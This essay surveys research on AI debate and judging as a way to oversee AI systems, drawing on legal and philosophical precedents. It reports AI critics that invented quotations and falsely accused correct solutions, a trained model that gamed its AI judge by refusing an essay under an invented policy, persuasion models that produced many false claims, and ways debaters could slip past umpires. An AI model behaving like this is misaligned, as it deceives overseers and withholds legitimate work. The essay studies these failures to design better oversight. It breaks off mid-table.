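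Under the limit, the critic often pointed to steps the proposer really had skipped. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles occasionally won a vote or two but rarely a majority. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy held. The limit reduced the damage from judge hacking but did not prevent attempts at it.

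A short critique can expose a real error. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer had to minimize an expression and assumed that a certain sum could fall to about 3.62. The critic explained in four sentences that no positive numbers satisfying the conditions give that sum. The judge checked the objection and rejected the solution, although it never found the true minimum.

Other errors take longer to explain, and Kenton and colleagues did not measure how often the word limit prevented a full explanation. Accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, so there is no sign that the limit mattered within that range. But in competition mathematics, one wrong step is often enough to make an answer wrong, while a long historical or legal argument may be wrong because of many small misjudgments, which a critic would struggle to show in 50 words.

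In a separate test without a critic, the researchers limited the proposer instead. It had to write its solution in numbered steps, each under a character limit, so that the judge could check one step at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary run with the judge alone, and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. A length limit may therefore hurt the side that has to explain a whole solution more than the side that has to find one flaw in it.

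### Answering second and speaking last

In a sequential debate, the second speaker hears the first before replying, so over three rounds the second speaker can answer three speeches and the first only two. The second speaker's closing speech also goes unanswered, which allowed the critics in the competition mathematics runs to reverse their position at the end without being challenged.

In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each speech having seen only the earlier rounds, so each can answer two of the other's speeches. This removes the imbalance but leaves both closing speeches unanswered.

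Carro and colleagues ran both simultaneous and sequential debates on their moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers. Each pair of models met 290 times in the sequential version, and the second speaker won significantly more than half of these debates in five of the six pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o did better in simultaneous debates and Gemini 2.0 Flash in sequential ones.

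Speaking second may not explain the whole advantage. The model that spoke first had chosen its side to suit the described judge, so it may often have left its opponent with the side the real judge favoured.

Human judges in the detective-story debates tended to favour whoever spoke first. If the direction of the bias varies between judges, treating both sides alike is safer than giving the first speaker a fixed bonus, which would sometimes make the bias worse.

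A proposer and a critic can't speak at the same time, because the critic needs a solution to criticize. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried giving the proposer the last word, in a reply to the critique. The reply brought no benefit with the ordinary judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words.

The weakened judge did worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best when the proposer could also reply. With the reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been under the ordinary judge with only a critic. Without it, the critic had learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer also resorted to capital letters and accusations when it could reply, but the judge focused more on the mathematics.

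The reply in this experiment both added a speech and took the last word away from the critic. In the competition mathematics runs, extra speeches left the critic speaking last, and the judge got worse. That suggests the last word matters, but the models, problems and instructions also differed. A clearer test would keep the number of speeches the same and change only who speaks last.

| Remedy | How it helps | Evidence |
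|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous speeches | Neither side can tailor its current speech to the other's | Carro and colleagues compared them with sequential speeches but could not measure accuracy |
| Showing the judge the speeches in both orders | Evens out a preference for a position on the page | Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues used it as a precaution; it does not work when one speech answers the other |
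| Two debates, with a different side opening each | Gives each side both positions | Irving and colleagues proposed it; Carro and colleagues alternated the opening model, but the two sides of a question did not always change places |
| Giving the proposer the last word | Lets the proposer answer the critique | Helped the weakened judge of Kenton and colleagues, though the extra speech may explain why |
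| Telling the judge to ignore who spoke last | Asks the judge to correct for its own bias | Kenton and colleagues did this whenever the proposer could reply, with no comparison |
| Barring new points from the last speech | Prevents a surprise that nobody can answer | None of these experiments tried it |

The last remedy would have stopped the critics' final reversals, but someone would have to decide whether a point was new. In their post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that other debate formats, or more rules in the judge's instructions, might reduce the critic's hacking, and they plan further work on it. They also think some advantage for the critic is useful because it forces the proposer to write a solution that can withstand attack.

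### When the true answer takes longer to explain

Software can count words, so debaters have no grounds to dispute the total. But equal word limits do not always give both sides an equal chance to explain. The borrower can say "I paid her in cash on Tuesday" in seven words. To refute him, the lender may have to go through his bank withdrawals, her train tickets and a neighbour's account of that afternoon.

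As before, her evidence adds 0.4 to her log-odds of winning and his appeal to sympathy subtracts 0.35, so she wins about 51% of the time. If a length limit cuts off her explanation so that it adds only 0.15, but his short appeal still fits, her chance falls to 45%.

A limit can also help her. Suppose her explanation fits within it, and without it he would make further irrelevant appeals worth another 0.3. Her chance would then be 44% without the limit and 51% with it. Whether the limit favours the truth depends on which side would have used the extra words better, and an organizer setting one limit for many debates cannot know that for each of them.

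A length limit can do less harm when a debater has several speeches instead of one. In the prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues, no statement has to be long, because each one narrows the dispute until the judge can check a single number. A critic limited to one speech of 150 words can name a doubtful step, but it cannot explain the error later if the judge fails to see it.

An organizer could also copy the Athenian practice of stopping the water clock for documents. The lender could then present her bank records without cutting any of her argument. But the Athenians also stopped the clock for affidavits, so a litigant with many helpful friends could put much of his case to the jury without using his speaking time. AI debaters would have the same reason to move their arguments into any material that didn't count toward the limit.

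The Athenians gave more time to larger claims. The sum at stake is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to how much explanation a case needs, since a large debt may rest on one signed contract and a small one on months of muddled payments. Setting limits by difficulty would be fairer, but the organizer would have to judge the difficulty before hearing the debate. If debaters could ask for more words, they would also always have a reason to say the question was hard.

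## Making the judge check claims instead of weighing impressions

Limits on length and speaking order restrict the speakers, but the judge can still pick the side that made the better impression. Other rules change the judge's task. In the loan case, the judge would check whether the borrower's bank statement shows that he withdrew £500, instead of asking which neighbour seems more trustworthy. The detective-story debates suggest that this might help, since judges who focused on physical evidence were right more often than those who wrote about motive and opportunity.

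### Small steps in Greek dialectic

Book VIII of Aristotle's *Topics* advises both sides in a dialectical contest. The questioner has to ask questions that the other person can accept or reject, so "Is a man an animal that walks on two feet?" is allowed but "What is a man?" is not.

Suppose the lender questions her neighbour in this way. He agrees that he paid her in cash on Tuesday, that he withdrew the money from his bank the day before, and that he has only one account. She shows him his statement, and he agrees that it lists no withdrawal on Monday. His answers can't all be true, and the judge can see this without forming an opinion of his character.

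Aristotle also explains when the answerer may refuse to agree. If a question is obscure, he can say that he doesn't understand it, and if it has two meanings, he can accept one and reject the other. He shouldn't grant a premise that is harder to believe than the conclusion it supports. But once the questioner has given several cases of a general rule and asked for the rule itself, the answerer has to accept it or produce a counterexample, which normally can't be the very case they are disputing. Requiring the questioner to ask for the rule also protects the answerer from someone who asks only about examples and then acts as though the rule had been granted. If the neighbour has to ask outright whether he always repays, the lender can mention a loan from May that the neighbour never repaid.

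A contradiction shows that at least one answer is false, but not which one. The neighbour may really have paid in cash and misremembered where he got the money. An answerer can also fail to challenge a bad step in the argument, as Polus did when Socrates tried to make him his only witness.

Aristotle advised questioners to hide where the argument was going by starting far from the conclusion and asking for the premises out of order, and he admitted that this was for the sake of the contest. A judge could then check every answer and still miss how the answers fit together. This kind of questioning would help a judge more if the questioner had to put the premises in order at the end.

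### The five-part argument

The Nyāya school had debaters set out an argument in five parts. The table shows its standard example beside an argument the lender might give.

| Part | Standard example | Loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | There is fire on the hill | He did not hand her £500 on Tuesday |
| Reason | Because there is smoke | Because they were in different cities all day |
| Rule and example | Where there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen | People in different cities cannot hand each other cash, as with a caller in Leeds and a friend in London |
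| Application | This hill has smoke | She and her neighbour were in different cities all Tuesday |
| Conclusion | So there is fire on the hill | So he did not hand her £500 on Tuesday |

The *Nyāya-sūtra* defines an example as something that ordinary people and experts understand in the same way, so the speaker has to start from a case that the opponent and the judge already accept. The judge then only has to decide whether the rule holds beyond the example and whether the present case falls under it. For example, what looks like smoke on the hill may be mist. In the loan case, train tickets could settle whether the two neighbours were in different cities.

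Under the points of defeat, a debater can lose by leaving out one of the five parts of an argument, or by giving a second reason or example. The commentator Vātsyāyana applied the rule against extra reasons and examples only where the debaters had agreed to it. When a speaker gives a single reason, the judge knows exactly what the case depends on. But some true conclusions rest on many weak signs, none of them enough alone, and a debater limited to one reason could not argue for those conclusions properly.

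An accepted example can also support a false rule. Everyone has seen a kitchen fire smoke, but it doesn't follow that all fire smokes. Indian logicians used red-hot iron as the counterexample. The five-part form puts such a rule in plain view, but someone still has to think of a counterexample.

### Why banning emotional language is not enough

A debater who may not plead, insult or flatter can still try to overwhelm the judge with facts, or with statements that look like facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied how well this works. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Each conversation used one of eight randomly chosen strategies and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with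 the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than that instruction. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average, so hiding the judge's identity might do little to weaken debaters like these.

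Hackenburg and colleagues then used AI and professional fact-checkers to count and rate the factual claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts raised its claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25 and lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

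| | Claims per conversation | Share inaccurate | Inaccurate claims per conversation (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all conditions | 5.6 | 16.0% | 0.9 |
| Conditions estimated to be most persuasive | 22.1 | 29.7% | 6.6 |

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Listeners may have responded to the number of claims without being able to tell which were true.

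The advantage of a fact-based strategy may not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the same instruction in an experiment on immigration and the minimum wage. Overall, it worked no better than a plain request to persuade. With GPT-4.1 it did clearly worse, lowering the share of people won over from about 17% to 13%.

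Neither experiment included an opponent who could challenge the claims. In a debate, the other side can point out a false claim, but correcting a claim usually takes more words than making it. Even if emotional language were banned, a debater with 150 words could answer only a few of 22 claims, and a judge who went by the overall impression might count the rest as unanswered.

### Quotations that software can check

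Software can confirm some of the debaters' claims for the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the debates were about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Most of the debaters were students on New York University's debate team. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted exact quotations in yellow and listed them beside the debate in the order they appeared in the story.

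Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, in which one person argued without an opponent for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges did worse in the consultancies even though consultants revealed more of the story in verified quotes, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5% in the debates.

The highlighting guarantees that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the speaker suggests. In the loan case, the borrower could accurately quote a message in which the lender wrote "I got your £500", and leave out that she was thanking him for repaying an earlier loan. In a debate, the lender can quote the rest. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that misled the judge, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

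The wrong verdicts had other causes. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had not made good use of the available evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest a rule for the judge rather than the speakers, requiring another round after the first one and whenever the judge has just changed sides.

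Khan and colleagues used the same kind of quotation checking. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage over consultancy in such experiments shrinks when the judge can also read the story. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the right passage for the judge rather than helping the judge reason about it.

Quotation checking also needs an agreed text. It can confirm a contract's wording, but not whether a step in a proof follows or a program works.

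### Treating an objection as a claim or as testimony

When the judge can already see everything, a critic can still help by showing where to look. Elasky and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with programming problems and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A proposer wrote an answer, and a copy of the same model acted as critic, giving reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Unlike the critics in the competition mathematics runs, this critic was free to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

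Plain accuracy can hide a judge's habit of accepting too much, so the researchers used macro-F1, which gives correct and wrong answers equal importance. With TP, TN, FP and FN defined as for the Matthews correlation coefficient:

macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

The invented judge that accepted all 70 correct solutions and 27 of the 30 wrong ones was 73% accurate. Its F1 scores were 0.84 on the correct solutions and 0.18 on the wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, was only 0.51.

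The table compares debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, according to a review of the judge's written reasons.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
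| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs but not the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge was on its own, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge more often summarized what each side had said without testing it.

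In one successful case, the task was to build a tree (a branching network) with n points whose subtree sizes added up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the sizes must add up to at least 2n − 1. With three points, the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, from a centre joined to two tips, so the program was wrong to allow a total of 3. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

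In one failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when n = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that looked thorough, but the row for n = 0 described a special case that the program did not contain, and the judge confidently dismissed the objection. Asking a judge to show its checks is therefore not enough, because it can write what looks like a check without doing one.

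Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. On the three successful pairs, verdicts with and without the later speeches agreed 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not bring the same benefit as debate, so the gain did not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

These results fit the old rules that made an objector name a particular premise. But the experiment tested only five pairs, and both conditions failed together in the two unsuccessful ones, so it can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The gain for the first Qwen pair also halved, to 7.3 points, when the judge was given a simpler instruction. Nobody had trained these critics on verdicts, and a critic trained that way might learn to make objections that are tedious to check, or that a careless judge accepts.

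### When a few fact-checks help the wrong side

An experiment from April 2026 found that a little checking was worse than none. A researcher had an AI model write descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, with one defending each answer. The debaters could read the descriptions, which were hidden from the judge.

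After the debate, the judge could send a limited number of factual statements to another model that had the description. This fact-checker classified each statement as supported by the description, contradicted by it or not addressed. The judge was either Llama 3.3 70B again or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

| Fact-checks allowed | Dishonest debater's wins, larger judge | Dishonest debater's wins, smaller judge |
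|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

The larger judge chose the wrong side in about 30 of 318 debates when it had two fact-checks, and in 6 when it had none. The researcher read the debates in which fact-checking had changed a right verdict to a wrong one and found two main causes.

For the larger judge, the cause in about 60% of cases was a misleading answer about something the honest debater had said. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that an organization had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether anyone had disputed it. The fact-checker should have said so, but it answered "no", and the judge lost confidence in the honest side even though the debater's claim was true in substance.

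The smaller judge's errors usually (about 80%) came from checking the wrong statement. It confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then accepted the rest of that debater's case. In the loan case, the judge might confirm that the borrower was at home on Tuesday and conclude that he had paid.

Suppose a dishonest debater makes ten claims, and only the one that matters is false. A judge who checks two at random will miss the false claim 80% of the time, and a judge who checks five will miss it half the time. The debater can improve these odds by adding more true but irrelevant claims, so packing an argument with facts helps even against a judge who does some checking.

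Better fact-checking would remove much of the larger judge's problem, which came partly from the fact-checker's mistakes. Fixing the smaller judge's problem would take a better choice of claims to check. One remedy would be to let the opponent choose them, because the honest side usually knows which claim is false, but this experiment did not try that.

The result for twenty checks is uncertain because it comes from only 39 debates. A judge that was wrong 2% of the time, about the rate with no fact-checks, would get all 39 right about 45% of the time. The larger judge also did so well without fact-checks that they could have improved its accuracy only slightly. On harder questions, where arguments alone leave the judge unsure, a few checks might help more than they hurt.

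### People who check and grow more confident

People have similar trouble when they choose what to look up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into.

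After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. They would have done at least as well by always agreeing with GPT-4, whose answers were right 75% of the time.

Research increased their confidence in the model's answer even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that the only possible conclusion was that the AI was correct.

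Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and research exposes a wrong answer one time in five and never casts doubt on a right one. A person who finds nothing should raise their confidence from 75% to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%. If research exposed wrong answers four times in five, they should raise it to about 94%. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would become less confident in wrong answers on average, because the occasional discovery of an error would outweigh the small increases. The participants instead became more confident in wrong answers on average.

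The suggestions did not direct participants to the errors. Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Some participants looked up each suggested point, found that it matched what the model had said, and took this as confirmation of the model's answer. Like the smaller judge in the fictional-worlds experiment, they had confirmed things that did not decide the question.

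An earlier experiment by the same team gives some support to hearing both sides. In the extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar topics, half of them after reading arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those who had read them were right more often when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

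These results look less favourable than those of Rahman and colleagues on COVID-19 claims, but the consultant in the Rahman study was wrong about half the time, which made trusting it a poor strategy. Agreeing with a model that is right 75% of the time is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any such method had beaten a leading model that chose its own answer.

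The participants were not experts, and neither experiment used a debate with several rounds. Someone who could search well, or who had an opponent pointing to the doubtful step, might do better. AI judges may have the same problem, since *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) found confirmation bias in language models trying to discover a rule.

### Reducing a large claim to small ones

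The prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues works because the critic can tell which half of the count is false. In other debates, a dishonest debater may be able to use what researchers call an obfuscated argument, splitting a false claim into many steps so that nobody can find the faulty one. An honest opponent then knows that something is wrong but loses because they can't say where.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to deal with this problem. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe how it works:

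1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks the one whose probability it thinks is most mistaken.
4. They repeat these steps with that claim until they reach one simple enough to check directly.

The estimator doesn't have to find the faulty step. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator can give each step a probability of 0.99. The prover gains only by pointing to a step where this estimate is badly wrong, and it can't identify one, so hiding the flaw gives it no advantage.

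Even in theory, the method's mathematical guarantee covers only arguments in which small changes to the probabilities of the steps make little difference to the main claim. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps that must all be true. If each step has a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being right, but at 99.9% per step that rises to 90%, so a tiny disagreement about each step would decide the case.

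Guan and Hou tried to train models to debate this way about long reading passages. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and had stronger models check the final claims. They penalized the estimator by the square of its error on each claim and rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

Neither side learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's reward was mostly negative. The provers often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it, so even a correct check at the end was little help in answering the original question. In one example, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every stage, although it had been given the passage.

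Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence for this is weak. The smallest prover hardly changed from its starting point, so the experiment can't show how a prover would behave once it had learned to respond to the incentives. They also kept the debates short and did not test arguments with hidden flaws, which the method was designed to handle. They recommend making the final checks reliable first, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training it together with the prover.

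## Who enforces the rules, and how the rules can be abused

Any rule against playing to the judge needs somebody to enforce it. Suppose the rules of the loan case exclude the borrower's story about his sick mother. A clerk could delete the story before the judge reads the borrower's statement. The judge could hear the story and then try to disregard it. Or the court could leave the story in and penalize the borrower afterwards.

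Deleting the story restores the lender's 60% chance of winning. If the judge disregards half of the story's effect, the lender wins about 56% of the time. Fining the borrower leaves the lender's chance at 51%, because the judge has still heard the story. A fine protects the lender only if the borrower expects it and leaves the story out.

### Telling people to disregard what they have heard

When jurors in American courts hear something inadmissible, the judge often instructs them to ignore it. Psychologists have tested such instructions on mock jurors, volunteers who follow a fictional trial and give a verdict. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to ignore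 it did not fully remove the effect.

The remaining effect was small but consistent, according to a passage quoted in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013). It was smaller when the judge explained that the evidence was unreliable or irrelevant, and larger when the judge gave no reason or said that the evidence had been obtained illegally.

Sklansky, a law professor, concludes that instructions to ignore evidence work imperfectly, but he thinks they work better than many experiments suggest. Some experiments compared instructed jurors only with jurors who had never heard the evidence, which he likens to testing a drug by comparing treated patients with people who were never ill. In an invented example, 50% of jurors convict without hearing the evidence, 70% convict after hearing it, and 56% convict after hearing it and being told to ignore it. The instruction removed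 14 of the 20 percentage points that the evidence added, but a study without the second group would report only the remaining 6.

He also points out that most mock jurors never discussed the case, although jurors who deliberate tend to remind one another to set the evidence aside. Some of the instructions also made little sense. In a 1977 experiment by Wolf and Montgomery, the judge excluded a police officer's testimony on a bizarre technicality, and jurors ignored it only if the judge did not press them to. Even when the judge gives a proper reason, it can backfire. Pickel found in 1995 that mock jurors disregarded a defendant's past conviction only when the judge did not explain the law behind the ruling.

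*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested four additions to the usual instruction to ignore such evidence: making jurors suspicious of why it came up, giving them a substantive reason to ignore it, having them commit to ignoring it, and asking them to advise future jurors. All four together worked best. In a second experiment, jurors who received all four convicted less often than the comparison groups. One of those groups had never heard the evidence, and a conviction rate below that group's would mean the jurors had overcorrected.

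### Professional judges

Before their work on sympathy, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested whether judges are better than jurors at ignoring inadmissible information (*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, 2005). They used the same method, adding inadmissible information to some versions of each case. In the settlement cases below, the materials reminded the judges that the information was inadmissible. In the other rows, the last column covers only judges who had refused to admit or use it.

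| Information to ignore | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| An injured man's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Mean award of $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The same man's demand for $10 million | Mean award of $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's admission to his lawyer that he never asked for what he now claimed | 55.6% ruled for him | 29.2% |
| The sexual history of a woman who reported a sexual assault | 49.1% convicted the accused | 20.0% |
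| An injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Mean award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| What a drug offender revealed after prosecutors promised not to use it against him | 78 months in prison | 85.9 months |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for the fraud convictions, which was marginal. The judges did manage to ignore what a search had found when deciding whether the police had sufficient grounds for it, and to ignore a confession taken after the suspect had asked for a lawyer. A law blog's summary, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), gives the conviction rates as 17.7% without the confession and 20.7% with it.

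These cases are an imperfect test of playing to the judge, because much of the information was relevant. Courts exclude a client's admission to his lawyer to protect such conversations, and a judge who believes the admission is not making a mistake about the facts. Judges may find flattery easier to ignore. The settlement demands are a closer match, since a plaintiff can name any figure he likes. The larger demand nearly tripled the average award.

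One judge who had read the privileged conversation added a box marked "recuse self" to the questionnaire and ticked it. Handing the case to a colleague would keep the information from the judge who decided it. In the drug case, the sentencing rules set a range of 78 to 97 months, so a judge who refused to use the information but was still influenced by it could add at most 19 months.

### Warning an AI judge

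One explanation for failed jury instructions, given in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, is that jurors may resist being told what not to think. An AI judge might follow a warning more readily, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that warnings can fail even when they describe the exact trick.

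Researchers trained small models to answer general requests, using scores from small AI judges. They had trained those judges on scores from a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which also evaluated the results. Early runs had produced answers written to manipulate the judge, so the researchers added to the scoring instructions a rule and some formatting safeguards against such answers.

When judges gave scores without reasoning first, the models trained on those scores eventually got almost perfect scores from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving one judge a written checklist for each request raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test from 87.8 to 89.7 (100 is perfect agreement), but the model trained on its scores still learned to exploit it. A judge's test results are therefore a poor guide to whether models trained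 on its scores will learn to exploit it.

With judges that reasoned first, scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, but one model had learned a trick. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and cited a policy against writing essays. It then wrote a line saying that its answer had ended, praised its own refusal and made up the text of the policy. Gpt-oss-120b still missed this pattern after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

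The model had no chance to adapt to the rewritten warning, so the failure does not depend on further training. But no opponent was present to point out that the policy was invented, and these judges are much weaker than current ones. Better judges help to some extent. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of two answers, the smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32.0% of its verdicts, compared with 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7.

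Changing the procedure can work better than a warning. Showing the judge both orders evens out order bias, and Zhou's judge caught far more errors when it had to write its own answer first. A warning against harsh critiques may also lead the judge to dismiss harsh critiques that are sound.

### When the judge is also the enforcer

Suppose a tactic raises a debater's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points, as in the detective-story debates. A win earns a reward of 1, and a judge who notices the tactic deducts 0.2. If the judge notices half the time, the tactic lowers the debater's expected reward by 0.014 (0.086 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.014). A subtler version that the judge notices only 30% of the time raises the expected reward by 0.026, so training would reinforce it without anyone intending that. If the judge noticed only 11% of the time, the share of human judges who could name the type of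 tactic, the deduction would have to be about 0.78 to remove the gain.

A debater can therefore also exploit gaps in the judge's ability to detect violations. Larger penalties help until the judge starts punishing innocent speakers by mistake, and they give debaters more reason to look for violations the judge won't notice.

In a jury trial, the judge decides what the jury may hear, and the jury decides the facts. A judge sitting alone does both, and so has to read material before excluding it, as the judges did in several of the cases above. A single AI judge has to do the same.

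The Temple article describes a brief that asked for a similar division for a recorded police interview in which the detective says he knows the suspect was there. The brief argued that the court should cut such remarks because no instruction would make jurors forget them. The US Supreme Court had accepted similar reasoning in *Bruton v. United States* (1968), which concerned a co-defendant's confession. AI debates are easy to edit this way because they are written, and the judge need not see a speech until somebody has checked it.

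### Umpires, opponents and software

A separate umpire could do the checking. Suppose it misses 20% of the versions of a tactic, and 30% of the versions would sway the judge. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, 6% of versions get past the umpire and sway the judge. If the umpire is a copy of the judge, it may miss mostly the versions that sway the judge, and the figure could be as high as 20%. An independent umpire slows the debater down but doesn't stop it, because even at 6%, a training step with 500 debates, each trying a different version, would contain about 30 successes to reinforce.

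An umpire can also delete honest evidence, and the judge would never know. To catch this, the organizer would need to keep the original speeches and check a sample of the deletions.

The opponent has more reason than an umpire to look for violations, and often knows the subject better than the judge. But objecting can backfire. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* explains that an objection can make testimony seem more important by showing jurors that a lawyer is worried about it. Reinard and Reynolds (1978), in an experiment that Sklansky lists, found that sensational evidence biased mock jurors only if somebody objected to it or the trial judge excluded it. Steblay and colleagues also found that evidence gains weight when one side contests it and the trial judge admits it. An honest debater whose objection fails may therefore do worse than if they had kept quiet. Sending objections to an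 umpire, out of the debate judge's sight, would avoid this.

Accusations can also use up the other side's time. Suppose the borrower accuses the lender of using jargon, appealing to emotion and misquoting him. Each charge takes ten words to make and forty to answer. If the lender has a limit of 150 words, answering all three leaves her thirty for her evidence.

Software can count words and match quotations, and eloquence does not affect it, but programmers must decide what it does when something goes wrong. In a separate experiment in which AI judges debated each other, Yang and colleagues used software that recorded a verdict for answer A whenever it could not read a judge's first reply. They had not saved the replies, so they could not tell how often this happened or how much of the change in accuracy came from debate. In a training run with the same default, a debater defending answer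 A could gain by provoking the judge into replies that the software could not read. They recommend keeping every raw reply, every intermediate verdict and a record of each reading failure.

### When a false accusation pays

Under Dharmakīrti's rules, an opponent who alleges a fault where there is none loses the debate. The researchers who ran the competition mathematics debates proposed a similar rule in 2026, after their critics had learned to denounce correct solutions. It would impose a large penalty on the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is baseless. Both rules rely on the proposer to expose the false objection.

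A small example shows when such rules work. Suppose a critic is reviewing a correct solution. If the critic admits that it found no fault, it still wins 5% of the time, because the judge sometimes rejects correct solutions even when no fault is alleged. If the critic claims a fault anyway, the judge believes it with probability *e* and the critic wins. Otherwise the judge sees that the claim is false. A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, so an honest critic's expected score is 0.05.

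If exposure costs nothing, the critic still has its 5% chance after a failed accusation, and accusing is worth *e* + 0.05(1 − *e*). This always exceeds 0.05 unless the judge is never fooled. If an exposed accusation loses the debate, accusing is worth *e*. With an extra fine F on top of the loss, it is worth *e* − (1 − *e*)F, so the fine that removes the gain is:

F = (*e* − 0.05) / (1 − *e*)

| Judge believes a false accusation | Value if exposure costs nothing | Value if exposure loses the debate | Extra fine that removes the gain |
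|---|---|---|---|
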